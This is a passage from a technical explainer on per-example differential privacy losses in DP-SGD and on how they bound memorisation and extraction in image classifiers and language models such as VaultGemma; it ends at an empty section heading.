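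### The examples with the largest losses are the ones the model gets wrong

Yu and colleagues also compared each ε_i with the example's training loss at the end of the run, and found a correlation above 0.9 between ε_i and the logarithm of that loss on every dataset. Theory doesn't guarantee this for neural networks, where an example can have a large loss and a small gradient, but the correlations were still 0.89 and 0.90 when they changed the clipping bound.

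This is a problem for an audit of memorisation, because the finished model should predict memorised examples well, and it predicts most of the examples at the top of this list badly. Those examples had large gradients throughout training, but the clipping and noise stopped the model from fitting them. Their large ε_i means that the accounting allows for a lot of influence, while their high final loss suggests that the model learned little from them.

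The list may be more informative about what a model would memorise if it were trained without noise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes a way to estimate memorisation without repeated retraining. It uses cumulative sample loss, which is an example's loss averaged over all the passes of a single training run. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also treats persistent difficulty during training as a reliable signal of memorisation. An example that stays hard for most of the run but ends with a low loss probably had to be memorised. The total used to compute ε_i is similar, since it is roughly the sum of the example's squared gradient lengths over the whole run.

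Yu and colleagues tested this with a simple membership inference attack, which labels an image as training data if its loss is below a threshold. Against models trained with DP-SGD, the attack did barely better than chance. Against models trained without differential privacy, it was right 79.7% of the time for cats, the class with the highest average ε_i under DP-SGD, and 61.4% of the time for ships, the class with the lowest. So the privacy losses from DP-SGD did predict which kinds of image were more exposed in ordinary training, but this compares whole classes and doesn't show that the ranking works for single images.

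In text, an account number and a page of garbled characters are both hard to predict, so both could keep large gradients for a long time. A list sorted by ε_i cannot separate them, even though only the account number matters. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, concludes that privacy loss often correlates with how strongly a model memorises an example, but finds no clear causal relationship between the amount memorised about an example, the information the example contains and the information the model exposes.

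Because ε_i is linked to loss, it also differs between groups. The CIFAR-10 model was least accurate on cats and most accurate on cars, and the average ε_i was 44.2% higher for cats. In the gender task on UTKFace, the group labelled Asian had the lowest accuracy, and its average ε_i was 35.1% higher than that of the group labelled Indian, which had the highest accuracy. The difference on CIFAR-10 might have been larger without the maximum ε_i of 7.8, since cats averaged 7.3. A common remedy for a group's low accuracy is to give it more weight during training, but Yu and colleagues warn that this would widen the gap in privacy.

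### The runs that didn't happen

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) object in *Gradients Look Alike* that Yu and colleagues treat the models produced during training as fixed, when they are random. Rerunning the training would add different noise and so produce different models, and the same image would have different gradients at those models.

Suppose an image's gradient has length 0.1 in nine runs out of ten and length 1 in the tenth. With the settings in the table above, Yu's method would usually report an ε_i of 0.5, and occasionally 7.5. Wang's definition covers all possible runs at once, so it gives the image a single value. That value is well above 0.5, because a one-in-ten chance of the longer gradient is far too likely for a δ of 10⁻⁵ to cover.

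The guarantee that Yu and colleagues prove is weak. It covers only outcomes that share the observed sequence of models up to the last step. The chance of the noise producing that sequence again is far below δ, so the inequality holds even with ε = 0. Their number is easier to interpret as the privacy loss of a hypothetical procedure in which each step starts from the recorded model, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. That is a reasonable summary of how strongly an image influenced this model, but it is not the ε_i in Wang's definition.

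One could instead take the largest cost that any run could produce at each step. Gaussian noise can in principle push a model almost anywhere, including to places where the image's gradient reaches the clipping bound, so this would probably lead straight back to the worst-case figure. Thudi and colleagues prove a composition theorem that uses an average over possible runs. For a run of T steps, it charges step t

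ln E[e^(m(α_t − 1)D_t)] / (m(α_t − 1)).

Here D_t is the step's Rényi privacy loss at order α_t, given the model at that point, E is the average over training runs, and m is a parameter of the proof. If D_t were the same in every run, the step would add D_t to the total, as in ordinary accounting.

The proof works backwards from the last step. It uses Hölder's inequality, a standard tool for splitting the average of a product, to separate that step from the rest. This raises the Rényi order needed for the remaining steps, with α − 1 growing by a factor of m/(m − 1). The proof then repeats this for each earlier step.

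With m = 2, α − 1 doubles at every step, so it grows about a millionfold over 20 steps. A very large m barely raises the order, but it turns the average into nearly a maximum over all runs, which the theorem was meant to avoid. Thudi and colleagues choose m = 3T and prove that the order then at most doubles. α − 1 grows by a factor of only about 1.4 over the whole run, so an order of 8 at the last step becomes about 10.8 at the first.

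### What ten retrainings can show

In their main experiment, Thudi and colleagues added one test image to the MNIST training set and trained ten small networks from the same starting point, for ten passes each, to estimate the average in the theorem. They repeated the calculation for 100 randomly chosen images. In the first few steps, the privacy loss at each step could exceed the worst-case figure, because the theorem uses its highest orders there. It then fell further and further below that figure. For some images, the final ε was less than a tenth of the worst case.

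An ε_i has to hold whether the example is added or removed, so they also compared runs with and without each of ten images from the training set. The privacy losses declined in much the same way.

On CIFAR-10, they calculated the privacy loss from single steps for 500 images at the beginning, middle and end of training. Many images had privacy losses orders of magnitude below the worst case, mostly in the second half of training. Images the model classified correctly had lower privacy losses on average than those it misclassified, and the gap was widest at the end. This agrees with the link Yu and colleagues found between privacy loss and final training loss.

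However, the theorem's average is taken over exponentials, so runs with a high privacy loss dominate it. In the setting with a worst-case ε of 10, the worst-case Rényi total at order 8 must be at least 8.4. The exponent m(α_t − 1)D_t for a step at the clipping bound is then at least 3 × 7 × 8.4, or about 175. Suppose the image's gradient reached the bound at some step in one run out of a million, and was zero at that step in all the others. The privacy loss counted for that step would still be about 92% of the worst case.

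Ten retrainings cannot rule out a one-in-a-million run. The narrow confidence intervals that Thudi and colleagues report describe how much the ten runs differed, so they don't account for runs too rare to have appeared. The low privacy losses at ε = 10 therefore depend on the assumption that bad runs practically never happen. At ε = 1, where the noise is heavier, the exponent is far smaller and ten runs are a much better guide.

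This also affects one of their more surprising results. For the tenth of MNIST images with the smallest losses, training with less noise (ε = 10) gave disproportionately lower losses than training with more (ε = 1). Thudi and colleagues conclude that more noise is not always better for every record. A less noisy model may plausibly learn easy images sooner, which shrinks their gradients. But the estimates for ε = 10 depend most on unobserved runs.

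### Do similar examples protect one another?

The title *Gradients Look Alike* refers to the idea that removing one image from the dataset should make little difference if many others have nearly the same gradient, because the others push the model in the same direction.

In standard DP-SGD, similar images reduce an image's privacy loss only indirectly, by teaching the model to predict that image, which makes its gradient shorter at later steps. The algorithm adds up the gradients in a batch and divides by a fixed number, so adding an image changes the sum by that image's own gradient, whatever else is in the batch. Two images with equally long gradients therefore have the same privacy loss at that step, even if one has a thousand near-duplicates and the other has none.

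If the algorithm divides by the actual number of images in the batch, an image's similarity to the others directly affects its privacy loss, because adding an image to a batch of similar ones hardly changes the average. Thudi and colleagues also analyse this version and find that larger batches can lower an image's privacy loss, whereas sampling more of the data usually weakens privacy. Developers are unlikely to use this version because it needs far more noise to protect against the worst case, a batch containing a single image.

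### What an auditor would need

An auditor can calculate a record's privacy loss at a training step from the record, the model at that step, the sampling rate, the clipping bound and the amount of noise, without the rest of the dataset. A developer could therefore give an outside auditor the saved models from training (checkpoints) without handing over the training data, and the auditor could test any text, whether or not the developer had trained on it.

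Yu's method needs the checkpoints from one run. The method of Thudi and colleagues needs checkpoints from several runs, and a complete ε_i also requires runs without the record. Ten extra runs for every record in a large dataset would be infeasible. But an audit of reproduction needs only the direction of the inequality that limits how much likelier an outcome becomes when the record is included. The theorem bounds that direction using only runs that include the record, so the same ten retrainings on the full dataset would work for every record.

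Both methods assume an observer who sees every intermediate model. Most people see only the final model or its outputs, so their chance of detecting a record may be much lower than ε_i allows.

### Filters: enforcing a budget instead of measuring a loss

Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, had earlier used the same per-step privacy losses to limit each example's total loss. Their filter gives every example the same privacy budget, keeps a running total of each one's losses, and drops an example from training when its budget runs out.

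They tested it with full-batch training, where every step uses every example and an example's privacy loss is exactly proportional to its squared gradient length. Suppose the clipping bound is 1 and each example has a privacy budget of 100 units of squared length. An example whose gradient is always at the bound can be used for 100 steps, while one whose gradient has length 0.1 can be used for 10,000. Ordinary private training would have to stop for all examples after 100 steps.

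The filter also avoids the problem of random intermediate models. Feldman and Zrnic prove that if an example's step-by-step privacy losses add up to no more than the budget in every possible run, the budget is a valid bound on its total privacy loss, even though the loss at each step depends on chance. In ordinary DP-SGD, nobody knows the largest sum that any run could produce. The filter keeps the sum within the budget by dropping the example from training before the sum can exceed it.

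| | Models along the way | Result | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | those of one observed run | an ε_i for each example, specific to that run | one run |
| Thudi and colleagues | averaged over possible runs | an estimated bound on Wang's ε_i | several runs |
| Feldman and Zrnic | any | the same guaranteed ε for everyone | one run, with the filter |

The filter mostly recovers privacy budget that a badly chosen clipping bound would waste. When Feldman and Zrnic had tuned the training well, it raised MNIST accuracy only from 93.3% to 93.6% at ε = 0.3, and not at all at ε = 1. When they deliberately set the bound 1.5 times too high, the filter raised accuracy at ε = 0.3 from 84.5% to 92.3%.

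The guarantee is the same for every example, so an auditor can't use it to tell examples apart. The auditor could roughly rank examples by the order in which they run out of budget. This ranking would probably resemble Yu's, since the examples that run out first are those whose gradients stay large.

Feldman and Zrnic also explain why a filter can't use Wang's per-instance loss. That loss depends on the whole dataset, so removing one person's record could change everyone else's running total and the step at which their records are dropped. Later models would then contain traces of that person's record even after the filter had dropped it. To prevent this, the filter counts the largest loss each record could have in any dataset that contains it. For a sum of gradients with Gaussian noise, this makes no difference to the loss from a single step, since the other gradients cancel out of the comparison.

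Counting only the privacy loss from what the published results actually revealed can fail, as Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) show in *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering*. Suppose a mechanism publishes a person's data with a tiny probability, no greater than δ, and otherwise publishes a blank. Each blank reveals nothing, so it adds nothing to the person's total privacy loss. A rule that continues while the total is within budget and the next step's risk is at most δ will keep going after every blank, until the mechanism eventually publishes the data. Taylor and colleagues construct a filter that avoids this by deciding whether to accept the next request before it takes the latest result into account. An auditor could make the same mistake by treating a low realised loss as proof that the procedure was safe.

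### Nobody seems to have done this for a language model

More recent work on language models has used these ideas only in part. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) calculates its guarantee from the amount of noise, the batch size, the number of records and the number of steps, which gives the same figure for every text sequence. *Private-RAG* (2025) discusses individual accounting and filters for a finished language model that answers many questions about a private collection of data, so its accounting doesn't cover the texts the model was trained on. No one appears to have published a list of ε_i for the training sequences of a language model trained with DP-SGD.

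One likely reason is the amount of memory and time required. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that calculating a separate gradient for each example takes much more of both than ordinary training. Yu's method also needs a gradient for every example in the dataset each time it updates the stored lengths. This is practical for 50,000 small photographs, but for a language model trained on most of its data only once, a single update would need as many gradients as the whole of training.

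An auditor could instead track only some of the examples, as Yu and colleagues did with 1,000 when they checked their shortcuts. Doing the same for 1,000 sequences at 100 checkpoints of a language model would take 100,000 gradient calculations, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train on hundreds of millions of sequences. A random sample would show roughly how the losses are distributed, and the auditor could add any texts that someone had complained about. The random sample would miss most of the rare outliers that nobody suspected.

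## What a small privacy loss rules out, and what a large one does not show

An auditor with a list of ε_i for a language model would still have to work out what each number implies for the text in question. For reproduction, the definition almost answers this by itself, because "the model completes this prompt with this text" is one of the outcomes S that it covers. Let p₀ be the chance of that outcome when the developer trains on everything except the record, and p₁ the chance when the developer includes it. Then

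p₁ ≤ e^(ε_i) · p₀ + δ.

In the observer's guessing game, someone who guesses "the record was in the data" whenever the model outputs the text has a false positive rate of p₀ and a true positive rate of p₁.

Che and colleagues use such inequalities to limit both extraction and counterfactual memorisation. The table, which assumes δ = 0, shows that the same ε can limit one strongly and the other almost not at all.

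| ε | Ceiling on p₁ if p₀ is 1 in 10,000 | Ceiling on p₁ if p₀ is 1 in a million | Largest possible counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0003% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.0007% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.015% | 0.99 |
| 8 | 30% | 0.3% | 0.999 |

### Long texts and repeated attempts

For a long text, p₀ can be so small that ε_i hardly matters. Suppose models trained without a 50-token passage would give each correct token a probability of about 10%. The probability of the whole passage is then about 10⁻⁵⁰. Even an ε_i of 100 would keep the first term of the inequality under one in a million.

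δ sets the ceiling for such a passage instead. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the ceiling is about 1 in 100,000, which is reassuring for a single text. But across a hundred million records, the same δ would allow the model to reproduce a thousand on average.

An attacker can also try more than once. If a model trained without the record would output the text in one sampled response out of a million, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 responses is about 1 in 1,000. At ε_i = 5, the ceiling on that chance for a model trained with the record is 15%. Extra attempts raise p₀ but leave ε_i unchanged, so an auditor has to choose the number of attempts before calculating a ceiling.

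All of this requires a value for p₀, which describes models that the developer probably never trained. The deployed model can't supply it, since it was trained on the record. An older model might, unless it was trained on a copy of the same text. A careless or self-interested choice of p₀ can make any ε look safe. In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) warn of this problem with their own bounds, which also start from the attacker's chance of success without the released model.

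### Texts the model would have output anyway

The inequality limits how much a record can raise the chance of an output. If p₀ is already 90%, the model will usually output the text even when ε_i is zero.

In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) conclude that a limit on distinguishing datasets is neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing extraction, and this is their main objection to using differential privacy as protection against it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on emails from the energy company Enron and compared the probability of short fragments before and after fine-tuning. Some fragments were likely afterwards but had been nearly as likely before. Others became many times likelier but were still very improbable.

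That conclusion is right in general, but Che and colleagues show that when a method is differentially private, an attacker can extract a secret more often than a chosen risk level only if the secret was fairly easy to guess without the record. A small ε therefore does prevent extraction of a random account number that appears nowhere else.

An auditor who has already seen the model reproduce a text can use the inequality to find a lower bound on p₀. Ignoring δ, p₀ must be at least e^(−ε_i) times p₁. With ε_i = 0.1, models trained without the record would reproduce the text at least 90% as often as models trained with it, so deleting the record would make little difference. The guaranteed minimum falls to 37% with ε_i = 1 and to 0.7% with ε_i = 5.

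How small ε_i has to be depends on what the auditor already knows. If p₀ is one in a million, an ε_i of 5 makes reproduction very unlikely. If the auditor has seen the model output the text but doesn't know p₀, ε_i has to be well below 1 to rule out the record as the cause. None of the CIFAR-10 images in the previous section would meet that standard, since their lowest value was 1.0.

Even then, a low ε_i rules out memorisation only from record i, not from other records that contain the same text. It also applies only to the chosen privacy unit. If the unit is a token sequence, a low ε_i does not rule out memorisation from the document as a whole.

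### The limit on counterfactual memorisation

Counterfactual memorisation compares average scores, such as the share of tokens a model predicts correctly. An average score between 0 and 1 obeys the same inequalities as a probability. If the average without the record is b, then under pure differential privacy (δ = 0) the average with the record is at most

min(e^ε · b, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − b)).

The second expression comes from applying the definition to the model's errors, with the two datasets exchanged. The gap between this ceiling and b is widest at b = 1/(e^ε + 1), where it equals

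(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2).

At ε = 1, the largest possible rise is from 27% to 73%, or 46 percentage points. At ε = 5, it is from 0.7% to 99.3%, so almost any memorisation score is possible. Knowing b can tighten the limit. If models trained without a text already predict 60% of its tokens, an ε of 1 allows a rise of at most 25 percentage points.

A high memorisation score also sets a lower limit on privacy loss. Zhang and colleagues gave the soup recipe a score of 0.58, so its privacy loss must have been at least 1.3 for at least one training set in their average (again ignoring δ).

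This works only if the score is bounded. Language models are usually scored by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct text. Log-loss has no upper limit, so a record could change the average by a huge amount through a few runs in which that probability is nearly zero. Che and colleagues prove that no function of ε alone can limit the change. If the auditor caps the log-loss at M, the limit becomes M · tanh(ε/2). With a cap of 10 and ε = 1, the limit is 4.6, which is a large change for a language model.

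Real training can stay far below these limits. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters, using a version of DP-SGD with ε between 0.05 and 16. They planted texts in the data between one and eight times, and measured memorisation did not exceed 0.006 in any of 28 settings. This is a weak test of the theorem, because the theoretical limit was low enough for a violation to be visible in only eight of those settings. It is also weak evidence that noise protects a text that occurs once, because such texts scored only 0.007 in training without noise.

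### One ε discards information

An (ε, δ) pair is one point on a curve. The full trade-off curve, f, gives the lowest false negative rate an observer can achieve at each false positive rate. Kulynych and colleagues show that re-identification, inference of a missing attribute and reconstruction of a record all obey the same rule:

chance of success ≤ 1 − f(chance of success without the release).

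The state-level data from the 2020 US census show how much the method of calculation matters. The release had ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A standard calculation from those two numbers gives an upper bound of more than 99 percentage points on an attack's gain over guessing. The bound is 73 points when calculated from Rényi divergence and 52 when calculated from the trade-off curve.

The noisy averages in the section on linear regression show the same thing for single records. There, r was the ratio of a record's shift to the noise, and the full curve gives

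p₁ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + r).

A record with r = 2 had ε_i = 10. For an outcome with p₀ of 1 in 10,000, multiplying by e¹⁰ gives a bound above 100%, which rules nothing out, while the curve gives a ceiling of 4.3%. The record with r = 1 had ε_i = 4.4, so tanh(ε_i/2) limits its memorisation to 0.98. The true limit is the observer's best advantage, which was 0.38.

A per-example audit would therefore be much more useful if it stored ε_i at many values of δ. Accounting programs can usually calculate each ε_i from the same training records with little extra work.

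These bounds come from work on reconstruction attacks. *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018) argued that even a very large ε can stop someone from reconstructing complicated data. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022), Balle, Cherubin and Hayes considered an attacker who knows every training record except one. They proved that under pure differential privacy, the attacker's chance of reconstructing the last record is at most e^ε times the chance that the best guess made without the model is right. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) found that two algorithms with the same ε can differ in how well they resist reconstruction. *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (2023) derived bounds from the observer's error rates.

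### The min-entropy rule

For a secret such as a PIN, one can estimate the chance of a correct guess without training another model. Che and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the text before the secret and may prompt the model any number of times, but must then submit a list of at most m candidates. The limit matters because the attacker may be unable to check which candidate is right, or may have only a few tries before an account locks.

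The min-entropy H of a secret is −log₂ of the probability of its most likely value, given everything the attacker knows. A random four-digit PIN has a min-entropy of 13.3 bits. If one person in twenty chooses 1234, the min-entropy of a chosen PIN is at most 4.3 bits, however varied the other choices are. Average entropy would understate this weakness, because an attacker tries the most common value first.

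Without the record, m guesses succeed with probability at most m · 2^(−H). Multiplying by e^ε and requiring the result to be at most a chosen risk τ gives the rule

H ≥ ε · log₂e + log₂(m/τ).

For ε = 2, one guess and a risk of 1%, the secret needs about 2.9 + 6.6 = 9.5 bits, which means its most likely value can have a probability of at most about 1 in 740. A random PIN is well within this limit, but a PIN that one person in twenty would choose is not. Each additional unit of ε adds 1.44 bits to the requirement, and allowing three guesses instead of one adds 1.6.

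The rule is sufficient under pure differential privacy for any pattern of guessable values. It is also exact for risks of up to 50% when the secret's possible values are all equally likely, because with any less entropy, some ε-private algorithm would exceed the chosen risk.

Some secrets are much easier to guess than others, and protecting them takes a smaller ε. In *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) calculated how small ε must be to keep an attacker's normalised advantage over guessing to 5%, at δ = 10⁻⁵. For a random nine-digit number, ε = 17.8 was enough. For the most predictable names in the Enron emails, ε had to be 2.37, and for the most common nine-digit passwords, 0.25. The figure for names depends on how well GPT-2 guesses them from the surrounding text, so ε might need to be even smaller against a better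 guesser.

Guessable secrets also make poor tests of privacy. Auditors often plant made-up secrets, called canaries, in training data and check whether the model outputs them. Che and colleagues tried this with their Pythia model at ε = 4, where the rule gives a threshold of 9.1 bits for a risk of 10%. The original model, which had never seen the canaries, guessed 32% of those below the threshold and none of the 39 above it. An auditor who extracted an easily guessed canary from the trained model could not conclude that the model had learned it from the planted record.

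### Which results apply to a single record

Most of the theorems assume a worst-case guarantee, whereas ε_i concerns one dataset with and without one record. Some steps in the proofs use only that pair, so they also hold for ε_i. Others average over secrets or datasets, so they need more than that one pair.

| Result | What the bound on privacy loss must cover |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on p₁ for a given p₀ | the actual dataset, with and without the record |
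| Limit on the rise in a bounded score for one dataset | the actual dataset, with and without the record |
| Limit on counterfactual memorisation averaged over datasets | every dataset in the average |
| Min-entropy rule | every value the secret could have had |
| Proof that the entropy threshold is exact, and the constant for repeated copies | all datasets |

The entry for the min-entropy rule is the most likely to mislead an auditor. Suppose a record contains "the door code is 482913". Averaged over all possible random codes, a model trained without the record produces the right code at most once in a million tries. But one such model might complete the prompt with 482913 far more often, perhaps because the number is also a common product code. The ε_i for the actual record limits how much training on the record can raise that model's chance of producing the code, but it does not show that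 the chance was one in a million to begin with.

To use the rule with per-instance losses, the auditor needs a bound on the privacy loss for every six-digit code that could have been in the record. A worst-case guarantee covers all of them. Without a bound for every code, the auditor has to estimate p₀ for the actual text, for example with reference models trained without the record.

Che and colleagues also state a per-instance version of the memorisation limit. They report a rank correlation of 0.998 between individual privacy losses and memorisation. However, the 500 instances in that test were simple randomised answers whose privacy losses the researchers had set themselves. The result confirms the formula, but it isn't evidence that ε_i would rank the texts in a language model's training data equally well.

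### Why a high value is only a reason to test

A high ε_i means that we can't put a small limit on the record's influence. It doesn't show which outcome the record made more likely. Training on a text might slightly change the model's predictions on thousands of unrelated prompts. Together, these changes could reveal that the text was in the training data, even if no prompt made the model output it.

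A large ε_i may also reflect a very rare outcome. Suppose a procedure publishes a record in full once in 50,000 runs and otherwise ignores it. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the record's ε_i is infinite, because the chance of publication exceeds δ with the record and is zero without it. Yet 49,999 out of 50,000 models would contain no trace of the record. An ε_i calculated by privacy accounting may also overstate the true loss.

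The natural next step for a flagged text is an extraction test. If the model reproduces the text, running the same test on reference models trained without the record can show whether they reproduce it too. If the model doesn't reproduce the text, a different prompt might still extract it, or the record may have influenced the model in some other way.

A low privacy loss can rule out memorisation of a record only if it is a valid upper bound. Empirical audits produce lower bounds, so their results cannot be used this way, and neither can the run-specific values of Yu and colleagues without further argument. An auditor who treated these values as upper bounds could miss memorised records.

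Che and colleagues proved that neither memorisation scores nor the extraction test controls the other, so the scores cannot replace the test. A text that passes a loss-based audit may therefore still be recoverable.

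## VaultGemma: a language model pretrained with the noise the theory needs

Developers train nearly all language models without added noise, so there is no meaningful ε_i to calculate for them. The main exception is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025. Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on the same data as the larger, non-private Gemma 2. The data consist of 13 trillion tokens, mostly in English, from web pages, code and scientific articles. The *VaultGemma* report gives a single guarantee for the whole dataset, ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the privacy unit.

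### Half a million sequences in every batch

DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, so a larger model receives more noise in total. For VaultGemma, the noise on each parameter had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the clipping bound C. Across a billion parameters, this gives a noise vector with a length of about 19,000C, while one sequence's clipped gradient has a length of at most C. In a batch of 1,000 sequences, the noise would have been at least 19 times as long as the sum of their clipped gradients. Google's team therefore used batches of about 518,000 sequences, spread over 2,048 chips. They also kept the sequences short, which freed computation for larger batches.

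Thirteen trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence had roughly a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering any given batch. Over 100,000 training steps, the average sequence entered about four batches. A fairly low noise level is sufficient because each sequence was used so rarely.

The privacy analysis assumes that the program draws each sequence independently, which produces batches of varying size, but chips work best with a fixed size. Google's team drew the sequences independently, then padded batches that were too small and trimmed those that were too large. They used a privacy accounting method designed for this procedure. Padding made up less than 2% of a batch.

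An ε of 2 makes this guarantee look weaker than it is. Because δ is so small, ε has to cover outcomes that occur about once in ten billion runs. The order-2 formula from the section on image classifiers better describes what usually happens. With VaultGemma's settings, even a sequence whose gradient reaches the clipping bound at every step has a total Rényi divergence of only about 0.0022. Pinsker's inequality limits an observer's advantage to the square root of half that number, or about 3.3%, whereas the limit calculated from ε = 2 alone, ignoring δ, is 76%. The 3.3% limit also applies to counterfactual memorisation, so training on a sequence can raise the model's average accuracy on it by at most 3.3 percentage points.

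### A million samples and no memorisation

Google's team ran the 50-token test from the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* on VaultGemma, using about a million samples of training text. They detected no exact or approximate memorisation. They did detect memorisation in every non-private Gemma model in the comparison, although the rates had fallen with each generation.

The guarantee made this result almost certain for unguessable text that occurs in only one sequence. It limits the chance of a completion to 7.4 times p₀ (the chance under models trained without the sequence) plus δ. When p₀ is practically zero, the limit is about δ, which allows an average of about 0.0001 completions in a million samples. An ε of 10 would have led to the same prediction, so the test can't confirm the value of ε. It is more useful as a check that the training code had no serious fault, such as leaving out the noise.

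The guarantee does not imply zero memorisation of text that many sequences share, such as licence notices, and a sample of a million texts probably contains some. VaultGemma may have failed to complete these partly because it is a weaker model overall. A non-private model of similar ability would have been a better comparison than the other Gemmas.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on text more likely to be memorised. They used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, always with the same continuation. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

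Some of these completions may be good guesses, since Diwan and colleagues report no control test on unseen passages, and Google does not list the Pile as training data. But in one example, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash (a string of 40 effectively random characters) and output the second half. That can't be a guess, so the model must have learned the hash in training, presumably from many copies.

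The two results are compatible if such passages are very rare in ordinary training data. If they had made up one in 10,000 of Google's samples, VaultGemma should have completed about eight of them. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how much a model memorises overall, but it is poorly suited to finding the texts the model memorises.

### People and books that fill many sequences

The privacy unit in *VaultGemma* is the sequence. Google's announcement of the model says that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, "VaultGemma essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model will generally be able to provide it. The announcement adds that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better when the developer knows which data belong to which user. Developers rarely have that information for web text.

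The standard rule for extending a privacy guarantee from one sequence to k sequences multiplies ε by k and increases δ much faster. Google's team sampled some documents up to seven times and counted identical sequences as separate units. For a text that appears in seven sequences, the rule gives ε = 14 and δ = 0.00002. At 13 sequences, or about 10,000 words, δ exceeds 1, so the rule no longer provides any guarantee.

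The limit on an observer's advantage stays useful for slightly more sequences. It grows by at most 3.3 percentage points per sequence, so it is about 43% at 13 sequences and more than 100% at 31. A novel of 100,000 words fills about 130 sequences. The guarantee therefore doesn't prevent an observer from working out that the novel was in the training data, or the model from learning its plot.

The guarantee still gives a writer some protection against copying. A sentence that appears only once in the training data lies within one sequence, or at most two, so the guarantee limits how much those sequences can help the model reproduce it. A phone number that appears at the bottom of 300 emails has no such protection. The 1,024-token unit therefore suits a rights holder worried about a particular unpublished page better than it suits a person whose details recur.

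In practice, repetition may weaken privacy less than the rule allows. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned VaultGemma and three other small models on data with planted email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. Without privacy protection, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B revealed at least half of the values that appeared ten times. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the four models revealed any value, even at 50 copies, where the rule would give an ε of 250. However, the fine-tuning runs were short, and the hash shows that a model can memorise repeated text despite private pretraining.

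### A list of losses for VaultGemma

VaultGemma was trained with noise of known size at every step, which is the main requirement for the method of Yu and colleagues. The training program also had to calculate the length of the gradient for each sequence in a batch so that it could clip the gradient. Storing all 52 billion lengths would take only about 100 gigabytes. However, the average sequence would have lengths for only about four of the 100,000 steps, and the method adds a privacy loss for every step. An auditor would have to estimate the lengths at the other steps from those few measurements.

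The alternative is to save checkpoints during training and calculate the missing lengths afterwards. Doing this for every sequence at one checkpoint would take about a quarter as many gradient calculations as the training run, so 100 checkpoints would take about 25 times as many. For just the million samples in the memorisation test, 100 checkpoints would take about 0.2% as many as training. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a public library that already provides much of the software, including tools for clipping, accounting and auditing. Google used parts of this library to train VaultGemma. The VaultGemma report contains no per-sequence losses.

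The list might be of little use to an auditor anyway. Google based VaultGemma's training plan on *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, in which researchers deliberately set the clipping bound low enough to clip most gradients. If Google did the same for VaultGemma, most sequences would have an ε_i close to the maximum, as a third of the CIFAR-10 images did. The noise that makes each ε_i calculable also limits an observer's advantage to at most 3.3%, even for a sequence at the maximum, so the differences between sequences would hardly matter.

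### The same ε with different amounts of memorisation

A developer can reach the same ε with many combinations of batch size, number of steps and noise. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, doesn't affect ε. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models with the same ε memorise to the same degree.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on about 33,000 Enron emails, and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on profiles of invented authors. For each ε between 1 and 16, they varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, and adjusted the noise to keep ε the same. This gave 15 or 23 combinations for GPT-2, depending on its size, and 60 for each Llama setting. They kept only models with at least 90% of the best model's improvement. For the emails, one of their measures was the length of the shortest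 prompt that produced a secret such as a phone number. For the profiles, they asked the model which genre an author writes in.

At ε = 8, on a version of the profiles made four times as long by paraphrasing, some 7-billion-parameter models named the right genre more than 80% of the time, while others learned little about the authors. In the GPT-2 experiments at ε = 4, raising any of the three settings increased memorisation, and doubling the learning rate had about four times the effect of doubling the batch size. For a fixed amount of computation, larger batches with fewer steps led to less memorisation.

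These results don't violate the guarantee, which is only an upper limit and applies to one record at a time, whereas the paraphrased profiles repeat each fact in several records. But the results are a reason not to treat ε as a measurement of memorisation. Two developers could truthfully report the same ε for a text when only one of their models reproduces it. A per-example ε_i would have the same weakness, since the learning rate affects it only indirectly, through the gradients at later steps.

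Hu and colleagues also audited each finished model by attacking it to estimate its actual privacy loss, but the estimates had a correlation of only −0.13 with memorisation. They can't tell whether the audit was too weak or the two quantities are unrelated. Their calculations of ε assumed independent sampling, although they trained on shuffled batches. This common shortcut can understate the privacy loss, but it shouldn't affect the main comparison much because they treated all the models the same way.

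Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment for private pretraining, where each run costs far more. A small version would be worth doing because Google's team found various training plans with about the same predicted performance. If those plans differ in how much they memorise, a developer could choose the one that memorises least with little loss in predicted performance.

### What private pretraining costs

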